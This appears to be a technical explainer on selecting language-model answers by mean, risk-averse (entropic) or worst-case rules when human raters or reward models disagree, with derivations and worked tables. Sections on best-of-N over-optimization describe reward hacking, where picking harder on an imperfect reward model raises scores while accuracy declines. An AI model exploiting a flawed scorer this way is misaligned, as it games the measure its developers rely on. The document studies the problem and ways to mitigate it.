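# Choosing among language-model answers when raters disagree: average-score, risk-averse and worst-case rules

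## Background: picking one answer from several scored ones

A large language model samples each next piece of text from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. At inference time, when a finished model answers users, developers can have it write K answers to one prompt (the candidate pool), score each one, and show the user the answer with the highest score. Most papers call this procedure best-of-N or best-of-K sampling.

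Choosing an answer is harder when each one has several scores that disagree. Ten people may like the same answer to very different degrees, or two scoring programs may rank it differently. The usual approach is to average the scores and ignore how far apart they are. Some researchers have proposed rules that also penalize an answer for the disagreement. Whether those rules give people better answers depends a good deal on what the disagreement consists of.

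### Where the scores come from

In the simplest arrangement, several people rate every candidate answer, say from 1 to 10, and the selection rule takes the one with the highest average. This is called mean reranking. Nobody can run such a panel for every prompt a public assistant receives, so developers usually substitute a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number predicting how much people would like the answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the common way to build one in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Engineers take a pretrained language model, replace the final layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on human judgments.

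Those judgments are mostly comparisons. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. To turn picks into numbers, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the chance of each pick to the difference between two scores:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being picked. If A leads by one point, the chance is about 73%, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded picks as well as possible. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding five points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score of 4.5 has no meaning on its own.

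The formula gives each answer one score, regardless of who is choosing. Suppose 75% of picks favour A over B. Bradley–Terry assumes that every rater judges answers on the same quality scale, with some error, and would pick A three times in four. But the same data would arise if three quarters of raters always preferred A and the rest always preferred B. Liu and colleagues write that the model implicitly assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. A single scale also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that human preferences do contain cycles, because different qualities of the answers decide different comparisons.

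*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters differ, the fitted score orders answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that raters prefer an answer to the alternatives. This order can differ sharply from the order by average satisfaction. The paper's example is a college-admissions assistant whose customers mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. To use invented numbers, if 80% of customers gain 1 point of satisfaction when the assistant omits the grant and the other 20% lose 9 points, omitting it lowers average satisfaction by 1 point. But omitting it still gets a Bradley–Terry score about 1.4 higher than mentioning it, because 80% of the comparisons favour omitting it and the comparisons don't record how strongly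 each customer prefers an answer.

More picks of the same kind do not help, because the fitted scores settle on the Borda ordering even with unlimited data (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*). The paper proposes recording how long each rater takes, on the theory that people choose faster when they feel strongly, and recovering the average preference from choices and times together. Standard preference datasets do not include those times. For now, then, "the highest mean" can refer to either the highest average of human ratings or the highest reward-model score, which is not an average of anyone's satisfaction.

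### Two answers with the same mean

An average hides how much raters disagree, even when they all give honest numerical ratings. Suppose every rater gives answer A a 6, while half give answer B a 10 and half give it a 2. Both answers have a mean of 6, so mean reranking doesn't distinguish between them. Pairwise comparisons hide the difference too. Half the raters pick A and half pick B, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two answers equal scores.

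If B's low ratings rise from 2 to 3, its mean becomes 6.5 and mean reranking selects it every time. Half of the users would have been three points better off with A, but the other half are four points better off with B, so this is not obviously a mistake. Averaging trades one group's loss against the other's gain, but the mean alone doesn't show that tradeoff.

### Four sources of spread

All of this assumes that the 10s and the 2s came from people with different tastes, which no one can tell from the scores alone. At least four processes can produce widely separated scores, and the literature often calls them all "disagreement" or "uncertainty". For example, *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a risk-averse selection method, defines user satisfaction as one random quantity that includes both differences in preference and noise in the evaluation.

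**People want different things** from an answer, such as bluntness or gentleness. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, call this kind of disagreement "signal". It arises when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, as when they decide whether a sympathetic remark ending in "Bless them!" counts as religious speech. There is no single correct label for additional raters to converge on. They contrast signal with "noise", such as lapses of attention and unclear instructions, and add that even the most subjective task contains some noise.

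The same rater can score the same answer very differently on different occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater in a dataset of conversations with language models who scored an identical exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The greeting offers nothing to have a preference about, while the reply about West can look balanced or evasive depending on what the rater has in mind that day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest in which 10 people repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer in 68% of 75 cases, and in only 17 of 29 where the original preference had been slight.

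Two reward models can score the same answer differently even after training on identical data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten and found that the variance of their scores for a given answer ranged from 3 to 14. Some of that variance may be harmless, because Bradley–Terry fixes only the differences between scores, so a model that scores every answer four points higher than another still selects the same one. But reward models also rank answers differently, which a constant shift in scores can't explain. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how reward models rank possible replies to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever, and finds that items' positions vary substantially between models.

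A reward model can give different scores to paraphrases with the same meaning. *reWordBench* (2025) tests for this weakness with 28 ways of transforming a reward model's input, including paraphrases that must preserve the meaning exactly. Zou and colleagues reword a candidate several times, score each version, and use the standard deviation of the scores as an easily obtained substitute for the spread among human raters.

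Differing tastes are real differences between people. Differences between reward models' scores, and changes in a single model's scores after rewording, are measurement errors, since they would exist even if every user agreed. Inconsistency within one person is harder to classify. It is an error in measuring how much that person values the answer, but it can also reflect the lack of a settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues describe another case that looks like differing tastes but may not be. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they have answered different questions, and the questionnaire needs to be fixed.

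Collecting more ratings can help show whether scores vary because tastes differ or because the measurements are faulty. If tastes differ, ratings of answer B will still split between 10 and 2 after a thousand more people rate it, and the extra ratings only measure the split more exactly. If one person is wavering, their average rating settles as they rate the answer many times. Averaging over more reward models likewise removes whatever errors they do not share. A rule that penalises spread therefore protects the people who would dislike the answer when tastes differ, and guards against trusting a bad measurement when the scores are faulty.

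The two sources of spread tend to occur together. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models and language models acting as judges match human ratings less well on answers about which human raters disagree. The paper suggests this may be because the training data consists mainly of examples with higher human agreement. If so, automatic scores are least reliable on the prompts where a disagreement-aware rule would most affect the choice of answer. How large each source of spread is in practice is a separate empirical question.

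### Selecting harder on an imperfect score

Measurement error inflates the winning score more as the candidate pool grows. If all candidates are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the top score overstates the answer's quality by an average of about 1.0 point in a pool of 4, 1.8 in a pool of 16, and 2.5 in a pool of 100. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value.

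Quality can also fall as the pool grows. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a defect that makes it outscore every sound answer, perhaps a confident tone around a wrong result. A pool of 4 contains at least one such answer about 4% of the time, a pool of 16 about 15%, and a pool of 100 about 63%. Over-optimization, or reward hacking, is when stronger selection on an imperfect score raises the score but lowers the quality it is meant to measure.

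Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, used 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, they stored 512 answers from each of three small language models, then used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring answer from pools of increasing size. As the pools grew, the average score of the picked answers kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose, peaked and then declined. Because these problems have right answers, the decline comes entirely from the reward model's errors and not from differences in taste.

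Researchers still disagree about how general the decline is. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as the pool grows or changes direction exactly once. It can rise and then fall, or keep rising without end if the scorer is good enough. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend the ordinary rule more directly. They prove that best-of-N with proper tuning is optimal for win-rate, meaning how often the selected answer beats another in a head-to-head comparison, under mild conditions on the language model and the reward model. But win-rate counts a narrow preference the same as an overwhelming one, so it is a poor measure for anyone worried about the half of the raters who gave answer B a 2.

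Penalising spread only partly protects against over-optimization. It works when the overrated answers are also the ones whose scores vary widely. If several reward models learned the same error from the same data, they will all overrate the same defective answer, and the spread of its scores will be small.

### Changing the rule without changing the model

The methods described so far don't change the language model. The better-known way to use human preferences is to retrain it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model and then adjust the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Changing only the selection rule suits a company that rents a model through an interface and cannot retrain it. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer adapting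 a third-party voice assistant to its customers' feedback. Such a company could also use a cautious rule for medical questions and a looser one for jokes.

Choosing from K candidates takes K answers' worth of computation for every answer shown, and a rule can select only from those candidates. If raters disagree about all K, no rule will find one that everybody likes. Studies also differ in which part of the procedure they change. Khalaf and colleagues mostly adjust how strongly the procedure selects, for instance by changing the number of candidates. Zou and colleagues give every method the same pool and vary only the rule, so any difference in outcome comes from the rule.

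The rules fall into three families. Mean reranking takes the candidate with the highest average score and ignores spread. Risk-averse rules lower the average when the scores are spread out, either by subtracting a penalty or by giving low scores extra weight, as the entropic value in DARC does. The worst-case rule takes the candidate whose lowest score is highest. Between answer A, with all 6s, and answer B, with 10s and 3s, mean reranking selects B, the worst-case rule selects A, and a risk-averse rule can select either, depending on how heavily its user chooses to penalise spread.

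## Mathematical results: the entropic rule and its worst-case reading

A risk-averse rule has to specify how much extra weight a low score gets. The entropic rule, which DARC uses, does this with one formula and one adjustable number. For an answer with n scores R₁ to Rₙ, it computes the entropic value

V = −(1/β) ln[ (exp(−βR₁) + … + exp(−βRₙ)) / n ]

and selects the candidate with the highest V. The positive number β sets how pessimistic the rule is.

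The entropic rule converts each score R into exp(−βR) and averages the results. Because exp(−βR) is larger for lower scores, raters who give low scores have the most influence on this average. The logarithm then converts the average back into rating points. If every rater gives an answer a 7, V is 7 for any β, but if the scores differ at all, V is below the mean.

### Five raters and four answers

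Suppose five people rate four candidate answers from 1 to 10.

| Answer | Ratings | Mean | V at β = 0.04 | V at β = 0.1 | V at β = 1 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10, 2 | **8.40** | **8.18** | 7.81 | 3.61 | 2 |
| B | 8, 8, 8, 8, 7 | 7.80 | 7.80 | 7.79 | **7.70** | **7** |
| C | 10, 10, 7, 7, 7 | 8.20 | 8.16 | **8.09** | 7.48 | **7** |
| D | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | **7** |

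At β = 0.1, each 10 in A's scores becomes exp(−1) ≈ 0.368 and the 2 becomes exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.819. The average across all of A's scores is then 0.458, so A's value is −10 × ln(0.458), or about 7.81.

Mean reranking picks A. The entropic rule also picks A while β is below about 0.045, then C until β reaches about 0.48, and B after that, so someone has to choose β. A rater who scores an answer g points lower than another rater gets exp(βg) times the weight. A's dissenter scores it eight points below the others and so gets 2.2 times the weight of each of the others at β = 0.1 and almost 3,000 times at β = 1, where the other four raters hardly matter.

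The worst-case rule ranks B, C and D equally, because each has a lowest score of 7. The entropic rule still selects B at any β above 0.48, because only one rater gave B a 7, compared with three for C and all five for D.

### The risk premium

The entropic risk premium, the mean minus V, is the amount an answer loses because its scores differ. At β = 0.1 it is 0.59 points for A, 0.11 for C, 0.01 for B and zero for D.

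Zou and colleagues give developers two ways to control this premium separately. The developer can set a budget τ, so that DARC selects the answer with the highest V among those with a premium of at most τ, or from the whole pool if no answer qualifies. With β = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, DARC excludes A and C and selects B. Alternatively, DARC can subtract a further λ times the premium from V. Since V is already the mean minus the premium, the score becomes the mean minus (1 + λ) times the premium.

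Unlike V alone, these controls can favor an answer that is worse for some raters and better for none. Every rater gave D a 7, while two gave C a 10 and the rest gave it at least 7. V always ranks C above D, because raising any single rating raises V. But in a pool of just C and D, a budget of 0.05 excludes C for its spread, so DARC selects D. Setting λ above about 10 has the same effect. The premium penalizes spread above the common score, even when that spread consists entirely of some people being happier.

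### The same number as a worst case

The extra weight that V puts on low scores can reflect taste, but it can also reflect uncertainty about who the users are. The five raters stand in for a larger population, in which more than one user in five may resemble the dissenter. V is the value that results when an adversary reweights the raters to make the answer look as bad as possible, but incurs a penalty for moving away from the panel's own weights.

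Let P be the panel's weights, with pᵢ = 1/n for each rater, and let Q be any other set of weights q₁ to qₙ that add up to 1. The price depends on the KL divergence,

KL(Q, P) = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + … + qₙ ln(qₙ/pₙ)

which is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. The adversary picks Q to minimise

J(Q) = (mean score under Q) + (1/β) KL(Q, P)

and the claim is that the lowest possible J is exactly V. Zou and colleagues prove this with a Lagrange multiplier, but for a finite panel some rearranging is enough.

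Write Z for the average of exp(−βRᵢ) over the panel, so that V = −(1/β) ln Z, and define a particular set of weights

q*ᵢ = pᵢ exp(−βRᵢ) / Z

Dividing by Z makes these add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

Rᵢ = V − (1/β) ln(q*ᵢ/pᵢ)

Now put this expression for Rᵢ into J(Q). The V comes out in front because the weights qᵢ add up to 1, and the pᵢ cancel, leaving

J(Q) = V + (1/β) KL(Q, Q*)

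A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. So J can't fall below V, and it reaches V only when Q = Q*. The worst-case weights are therefore proportional to exp(−βR), the same factors that appear in the entropic average.

For answer A at β = 0.1, the adversary raises the dissenter's weight from 0.20 to 0.36 and lowers each other rater's weight to 0.16. The mean under these weights is 7.14. Their KL divergence from the original weights is 0.067, which is multiplied by 1/β = 10 to give a penalty of 0.67 points. Adding the penalty to the mean gives 7.81.

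The derivation also gives a guarantee. Since J(Q) is at least V for every Q, the mean score under any reweighting of the panel satisfies

mean under Q ≥ V − (1/β) KL(Q, P)

Suppose 30% of real users react to A as the dissenter did, rather than 20%. That shift has a KL divergence of about 0.028, so at β = 0.1 the guaranteed minimum for their average rating is 7.81 − 0.28 = 7.53, and the actual average is 7.6.

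The guarantee covers only mixtures of the people on the panel, though, so V never goes below the lowest score they gave. If some users would give A a 1 and nobody like them took part, no reweighting can represent them. The adversary also chooses different weights for each answer, favouring rater five for A and all three lukewarm raters for C. A's 7.81 and C's 8.09 therefore don't measure any single population's satisfaction with the two answers.

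### From the mean to the lowest score

The penalty coefficient 1/β explains how V behaves at small and large β. When β is close to zero, even a small reweighting incurs a large penalty, so the adversary barely changes the raters' weights and V approaches the mean. When β is very large, the penalty is close to zero, so the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score and V approaches the minimum.

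How fast it gets there follows from one possible move. Putting all the weight on a single rater has a KL divergence of ln(n), or 1.61 for a panel of five. The adversary can always do this to the least satisfied rater, so

V ≤ lowest score + ln(n)/β

If m raters share the lowest score, the adversary can spread the weight among them, which lowers the cap to the lowest score plus ln(n/m)/β. The caps for B, C and D are therefore 7 + 1.61/β, 7 + 0.51/β and exactly 7, which is why the rule ranks B above C and D at high β.

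At β = 0.1, A's cap is 18.1, which is above the top of the rating scale and so has no effect. At β = 1, the cap is 3.61, and A's value equals it to two decimal places. Higher scores from the other raters could not raise A's value above this cap. The cap grows with the logarithm of n, so adding raters raises it slowly. If 99 people give an answer a 10 and one gives it a 2, the mean is 9.92, but V at β = 1 is only 6.57, so the rule selects D, which everyone rated 7. If that seems like the wrong choice, a β well below 1 is more suitable on a ten-point scale.

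For small β, a series shows which features of the ratings matter:

V ≈ mean − (β/2) × variance + (β²/6) × third cumulant

with further terms in higher powers of β. The variance here is the average squared distance from the mean. The third cumulant is the average cubed distance, which is negative when the outlying scores are mostly low and positive when they are mostly high. A has a variance of 10.24 and a third cumulant of −49.15, so at β = 0.1 the series gives 8.40 − 0.51 − 0.08 = 7.81, matching the exact value.

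Dropping the third term leaves a mean-minus-spread rule that penalizes only variance. This loses a distinction that raters would probably care about. Ratings of 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 and of 5, 5, 5, 5, 10 both have a mean of 6 and a variance of 4, so a variance penalty scores them equally, at 5.0 when β = 0.5. The entropic rule scores them 4.65 and 5.41, because it penalizes one unusually low rating much more heavily than one unusually high rating.

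The variance penalty also gives wrong results when β is large. At β = 2 it gives A a value of −1.84, although nobody rated A below 2 and the exact entropic value is 2.80. It gives C a value of 6.04, below D's 7, and using a premium budget can lead to the same mistake.

### Shifting and stretching the scores

Many other formulas would give extra weight to low scores. One reason to use exponentials is that adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which answer is chosen. Adding five points to every rating multiplies every exp(−βR) by the same factor, which the logarithm turns into a rise of exactly five points in every answer's V. This matters for reward models because Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores.

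Economists call this property constant absolute risk aversion. Someone with the utility function u(x) = −exp(−βx) dislikes a given gamble equally whether they are rich or poor. V is that person's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed score they would consider as good as the score of a randomly drawn rater. (If each rating is read as a person's well-being, the same formula measures social welfare.) *Convex Risk Measures*, a survey of the mathematics of financial risk by Föllmer and Knispel, cites a uniqueness result by Bruno de Finetti. If a rule's value is a certainty equivalent for some continuous, increasing utility function, and it moves point for point with the scores, it must be an entropic value or the plain mean. This is a good argument for the formula if the value should be a certainty equivalent. Other kinds of rules, such as taking the average of the worst 10% of scores, can also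 move point for point.

The exponential form also handles one kind of noise well. Föllmer and Knispel note that entropic values add up when the quantities are independent. Suppose each rating is the person's real opinion plus a random error, and the errors are independent of the opinions and equally large for every answer. Then, with enough ratings, the errors lower every answer's V by the same amount and don't affect the choice, so careless raters only increase the number of ratings needed. If the errors are larger for some answers, as they may be when a reward model scores an unusual answer, V falls more for those answers even if nobody dislikes them.

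Stretching the scale can change which answer the rule selects. Multiplying every score by a constant c gives c times the V that the original scores would have with cβ in place of β. So if the five raters had expressed the same opinions on a scale of 10 to 100, β = 0.1 would act like β = 1 on the original scale, and the rule would select B instead of C.

Zou and colleagues describe invariance to shifts as desirable because reward models are often identifiable only up to an affine transformation. But an affine transformation can stretch scores as well as shift them, and V is not invariant to stretching. When they combine several reward models, they address this by standardising the scores. For each prompt and reward model, they pool all the candidates' scores, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation.

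This puts the reward models on a common scale, but it makes the effective β depend on which other answers are in the pool. For the four answers in the table, the pooled standard deviation is 1.90, so a rule with β = 0.6 on the standardised ratings behaves like β = 0.32 on the original ratings and selects C. Removing A, which was not selected, lowers the standard deviation to 1.05, so the rule behaves like β = 0.57 and selects B. A developer who standardises scores should expect some choices to change when the pool changes, even if the original ratings of the remaining answers stay the same.

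### A fixed price or a fixed distance

The adversary in the derivation can reweight the panel by any amount but incurs a penalty for doing so. An alternative is to remove the penalty and limit the size of the reweighting. In this constrained form, the value of an answer is its lowest mean over all weightings Q whose KL divergence from the panel is at most a radius ρ.

The two forms have a simple connection. By the guarantee above, every weighting within the radius has a mean of at least V − ρ/β, and this is true for every β. The best of these lower bounds turns out to be the exact answer:

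constrained value = maximum over β of (V − ρ/β)

Föllmer and Knispel give this result with the signs reversed, because they measure risk rather than value. The worst-case weights are again proportional to exp(−βR), but β is chosen separately for each answer so that the KL divergence equals ρ. If ρ is large enough for the adversary to put all the weight on the lowest score, the constrained value equals that score. For A this happens at ρ = ln(5), about 1.61. With a fixed penalty rate on KL divergence instead, V reaches the lowest score only in the limit.

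For a single answer, every β has an equivalent ρ, but the two forms are not interchangeable when choosing between answers. A fixed radius allows the adversary to move the same distance on every answer. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online economics lecture, points out that under a fixed penalty the distance the adversary moves depends on the option being evaluated. At β = 0.1, the adversary moves 0.067 on A but only 0.010 on C, because C's scores are closer together and reweighting them gains less.

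Using the same radius for every answer, rather than the same β, can change which answer wins. At β = 0.04 the entropic rule prefers A to C, by 8.18 to 8.16, and the adversary moves 0.0092 on A. If the radius is 0.0092 for every answer, A's value is 7.95 and C's is 8.00, so C wins. At larger settings, the two rules can agree on the top answer but rank the others differently. The order is C, A, B, D with β = 0.1 and C, B, A, D with a radius of ρ = 0.067.

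For small amounts of pessimism, an answer loses about β/2 times its variance when β is fixed. Substituting this approximation into the formula for the constrained value and optimizing over β gives a loss of √(2ρ) times the standard deviation when the radius ρ is fixed. Halving the spread of the scores therefore cuts the loss to a quarter with fixed β, but only to a half with fixed ρ. A fixed radius penalizes answers that raters nearly agree on much more heavily. B, with four 8s and a 7, loses less than 0.01 points at β = 0.1 but 0.16 points at ρ = 0.067.

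A practical advantage of the constrained form is that multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change its choices. Doubling every score, for example, doubles the mean under every weighting, and the set of allowed weightings doesn't depend on the scores. Financial mathematicians call this form "coherent" and the fixed-price form only "convex", which is a weaker property. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains why the weaker category exists. Coherence requires that doubling a financial position exactly doubles its risk, but a very large holding may be harder to sell in a market with few buyers, so its risk can more than double. Nothing similar applies to a reward model's scores, whose scale depends on how the model was trained. Because that scale is arbitrary, a fixed radius seems the safer choice, and it requires only a quick numerical search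 over β for each answer.

A fixed penalty coefficient has an advantage when a developer cares about total satisfaction over many prompts. Entropic values add up for independent quantities, so choosing the best answer to each prompt separately also maximises the entropic value of the total. With one radius for the whole collection, separate choices need not maximise the total's value, and the risk penalty per prompt shrinks as the collection grows. Föllmer and Knispel prove that for n independent and identical risks, it falls in proportion to 1/√n. However, the same users come back with new prompts. Someone who dislikes blunt answers will dislike them every time, so their losses are not independent and don't average out.

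### Where the formula comes from

This mathematics predates language models. Zou and colleagues call the equality between V and the adversary's minimum a classical result. It is usually named after Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan, probabilists who worked on the probabilities of rare events in the 1970s. Engineers reached the same expression through risk-sensitive control, which is about steering a system when large errors do disproportionate harm. QuantEcon traces the expression to papers by Jacobson in 1973 and Whittle in 1981.

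The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used it to describe people who don't fully trust their own model of the economy. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes a decision maker who has an approximate model and fears that the truth is some distortion of it. KL divergence limits how large a distortion they consider. Economists call the form with a fixed penalty per unit of KL divergence "multiplier preferences" and the form with a fixed maximum divergence "constraint preferences".

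In finance, *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) introduced convex risk measures and proved that they can be written in a worst-case form, as the expected loss under the least favourable probabilities minus a penalty for how implausible those probabilities are. The entropic value, with its sign reversed, is a standard example. *Entropic Risk Measures* (Knispel and Föllmer, 2011) studied the version with a fixed radius.

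These traditions give two different reasons for using one formula. Jacobson and Whittle take the probabilities as known and use the formula to express an aversion to bad outcomes, while Hansen and Sargent use it because they doubt the probabilities. QuantEcon shows that both approaches give the same number, so nobody can tell from the rule's choices which reason is behind it.

Whether to lower β as more ratings come in depends on the reason for using the entropic rule. A developer who uses it only because five raters are a small sample should lower β to near zero once there are 5,000 randomly chosen raters. A developer who wants to avoid giving anyone a terrible answer has no reason to lower it, since more ratings don't remove a real split in tastes. If the raters were never a fair sample, say because they all live in one country, adding more of the same raters won't correct that. A paper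 that justifies its β by robustness should therefore say which of these problems β is meant to address.

### Reward-model ensembles as a special case

The same results hold when the scores come from several reward models instead of several people. The adversary then chooses how much weight to give each reward model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, June 2026), a theoretical paper, applies the formula to this case. Researchers who train several reward models (an ensemble) already commonly combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The paper shows that all three are limits or approximations of the entropic value.

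Their β is the reciprocal of the β used here, so a large β in their paper means little pessimism. The table converts between the two.

| Rule for combining scores | β as used here | β in Hahami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | approaches 0 | approaches infinity |
| Minimum | approaches infinity | approaches 0 |
| Mean − λ × variance | λ = β/2 | λ = 1/(2β) |

The first two rows are the limits derived earlier. The third is the series cut off after the variance term, which is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution, because all later terms are then zero, and approximate otherwise. The minimum suits a developer who thinks the reward models could be wrong in almost any way, and the variance penalty suits one who expects their scores to form a symmetric bell curve.

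Hahami and colleagues illustrate the problem with that last assumption using an example in which eight of ten reward models give a suspicious answer a high score and two give it a low one. When pessimism is strong, the variance penalty takes the answer's value below the lowest of the ten scores, though no weighted average of the scores could be that low. They still recommend the variance penalty as the default because ensembles usually have between three and ten members, too few to estimate the later terms of the series. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

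The concern about the later terms is reasonable, but the exact formula doesn't require estimating them separately. It uses the scores directly, its value can't fall below the lowest score, and it never prefers an answer that every reward model scores lower than the alternative. When pessimism is high, a single low score strongly affects the result, which is the paper's other objection to the formula. When pessimism is mild, the two versions nearly agree.

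The paper also offers what it calls a principled value for λ, reusing the coefficient of RLHF's drift penalty as the coefficient of the adversary's penalty. It acknowledges that the two coefficients have distinct roles and need not be equal, so this value rests on an assumption, which the paper says it makes for simplicity. Selection from a fixed pool of candidates has no training step to supply a coefficient, so the developer still has to choose β.

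Perhaps the most useful result in the paper is that the same ingredients can produce the opposite advice. If the developer has no adversary in mind and treats the true score as merely unknown, a standard way of deriving RLHF from Bayesian probability leads to

(1/β) ln[ average of exp(βR) ]

in the notation used here. This is the entropic formula with two signs changed, and it gives extra weight to high scores. Answer A's value at β = 0.1 becomes 8.83, above its mean of 8.40, and A wins comfortably. Hahami and colleagues choose the pessimistic version because they want to prevent reward hacking. Whether it does so depends on how reward models fail, and experiments have to test that, because the algebra works equally well with either sign.

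## Mathematical results: limited ratings and penalties on spread

A developer can also have a statistical reason for pessimism. The average of five ratings may be far from the average that all users would give, and the likely error is largest for divisive answers. The standard error of a mean, which is its typical distance from the true average, is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by √n, where n is the number of ratings. In the earlier table of five raters and four answers, the standard error is 1.6 points for A, which got four 10s and a 2, but only 0.2 points for B, which got four 8s and a 7. A's lead of 0.6 points over B could easily be due to chance.

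One response is to rank answers by a lower confidence bound, a value that the true mean exceeds with a stated probability.

### Deriving the bound

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved an inequality that gives such a bound from the ratings alone. Suppose n independent ratings lie between a and b, with sample mean m and sample standard deviation s (the version that divides by n − 1). Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

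true mean ≥ m − s √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7(b − a) ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The middle term is a multiple of the standard error. The last term accounts for the risk that s is misleading. If 20% of users dislike an answer, a random panel of five includes none of them about a third of the time, and the ratings can then look unanimous.

With K candidates, a 95% bound for each one isn't enough, because choosing the candidate with the highest bound tends to select one whose bound has failed. Zou and colleagues therefore apply the inequality to each candidate with δ/K in place of δ. The chance that at least one of the K bounds fails is at most K × δ/K = δ. This step, called a union bound, works even if the same five people rate every answer, although those five must still be an independent random sample of users. It changes ln(2/δ) to ln(2K/δ), which grows slowly with K. Going from 5 candidates to 500 at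 95% confidence makes the middle term only 37% larger.

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect which one has the highest bound. What remains is a mean-minus-spread rule:

select the highest m − λs, with λ = √(2 ln(2K/δ)/n)

Zou and colleagues don't claim that the constants are tight. They use the theory to choose the form of the rule, and they tune λ on held-out data.

### What five raters can guarantee

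Suppose a fifth candidate joins the four in the table, the scale runs from 0 to 10, and the developer wants 95% confidence. Then ln(2K/δ) = ln(200) ≈ 5.3, and the last term is 7 × 10 × 5.3 / (3 × 4), or about 31 points. For D, which everyone rated 7, the bound shows only that the true mean is above −24. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, cites a refinement that replaces n − 1 with n in the last term, but this reduces the term only to about 25 points. Under the original inequality, D's bound stays below zero until the panel has 19 people, and the last term doesn't fall below one point until it has 125.

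*Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems* (2019) notes that in small samples the last term dominates and often makes the bound vacuous. An older inequality by Wassily Hoeffding gives a tighter bound in this example. It subtracts (b − a)√(ln(K/δ)/(2n)), or 6.8 points, from every mean, so A's true mean is at least 1.6. But the subtracted amount ignores spread and is the same for every candidate, so ranking by this bound gives the same order as mean reranking.

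The spread-sensitive bound is the tighter of the two only with much larger panels. In the same example, this requires about 70 raters for an answer that everyone rates the same, 160 for one as divisive as C, and 1,230 for one as divisive as A. *Bounding Means of Discrete Distributions* (2021) found the crossover at roughly 500 to 600 observations in its tests. With only a handful of raters, the spread-sensitive bound can be used to suggest a ranking, but it provides no useful guarantee about that ranking.

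A developer can still use the ranking. The example uses λ = 1.456, and the table also shows the result for λ = 2.

| Answer | Ratings | Mean | Sample standard deviation | Mean − 1.456 s | Mean − 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10, 2 | **8.40** | 3.58 | 3.19 | 1.24 |
| B | 8, 8, 8, 8, 7 | 7.80 | 0.45 | **7.15** | 6.91 |
| C | 10, 10, 7, 7, 7 | 8.20 | 1.64 | 5.81 | 4.91 |
| D | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.00 | 0 | 7.00 | **7.00** |

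### Whether uncertainty justifies a penalty

Maurer and Pontil point out, as an objection to their own method, that an option with a high variance may just as easily be better than it looks as worse. Suppose one answer has a known true mean of 7 and a divisive one has a true mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 3.2. With five raters, choosing by sample mean picks the divisive answer about 36% of the time, and each time the chosen answer is half a point worse. A strong spread penalty prevents most of those mistakes. If the divisive answer's true mean is 7.5 instead, choosing by sample mean fails to pick it about 36% of the time, while the penalized rule fails to pick it most of the time.

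The argument for the penalty compares the guarantees of the two rules. Each answer has a margin w, the largest error its sample mean is likely to have in either direction. Under the lower-bound rule, the selected answer's true mean is at least its lower bound, which is at least the best answer's lower bound, which is at least the best answer's true mean minus twice the best answer's w. Under mean reranking, a similar argument allows a shortfall of up to the best answer's w plus the selected answer's w. This shortfall can be larger when a very divisive answer, whose w is large, is selected because it got lucky ratings.

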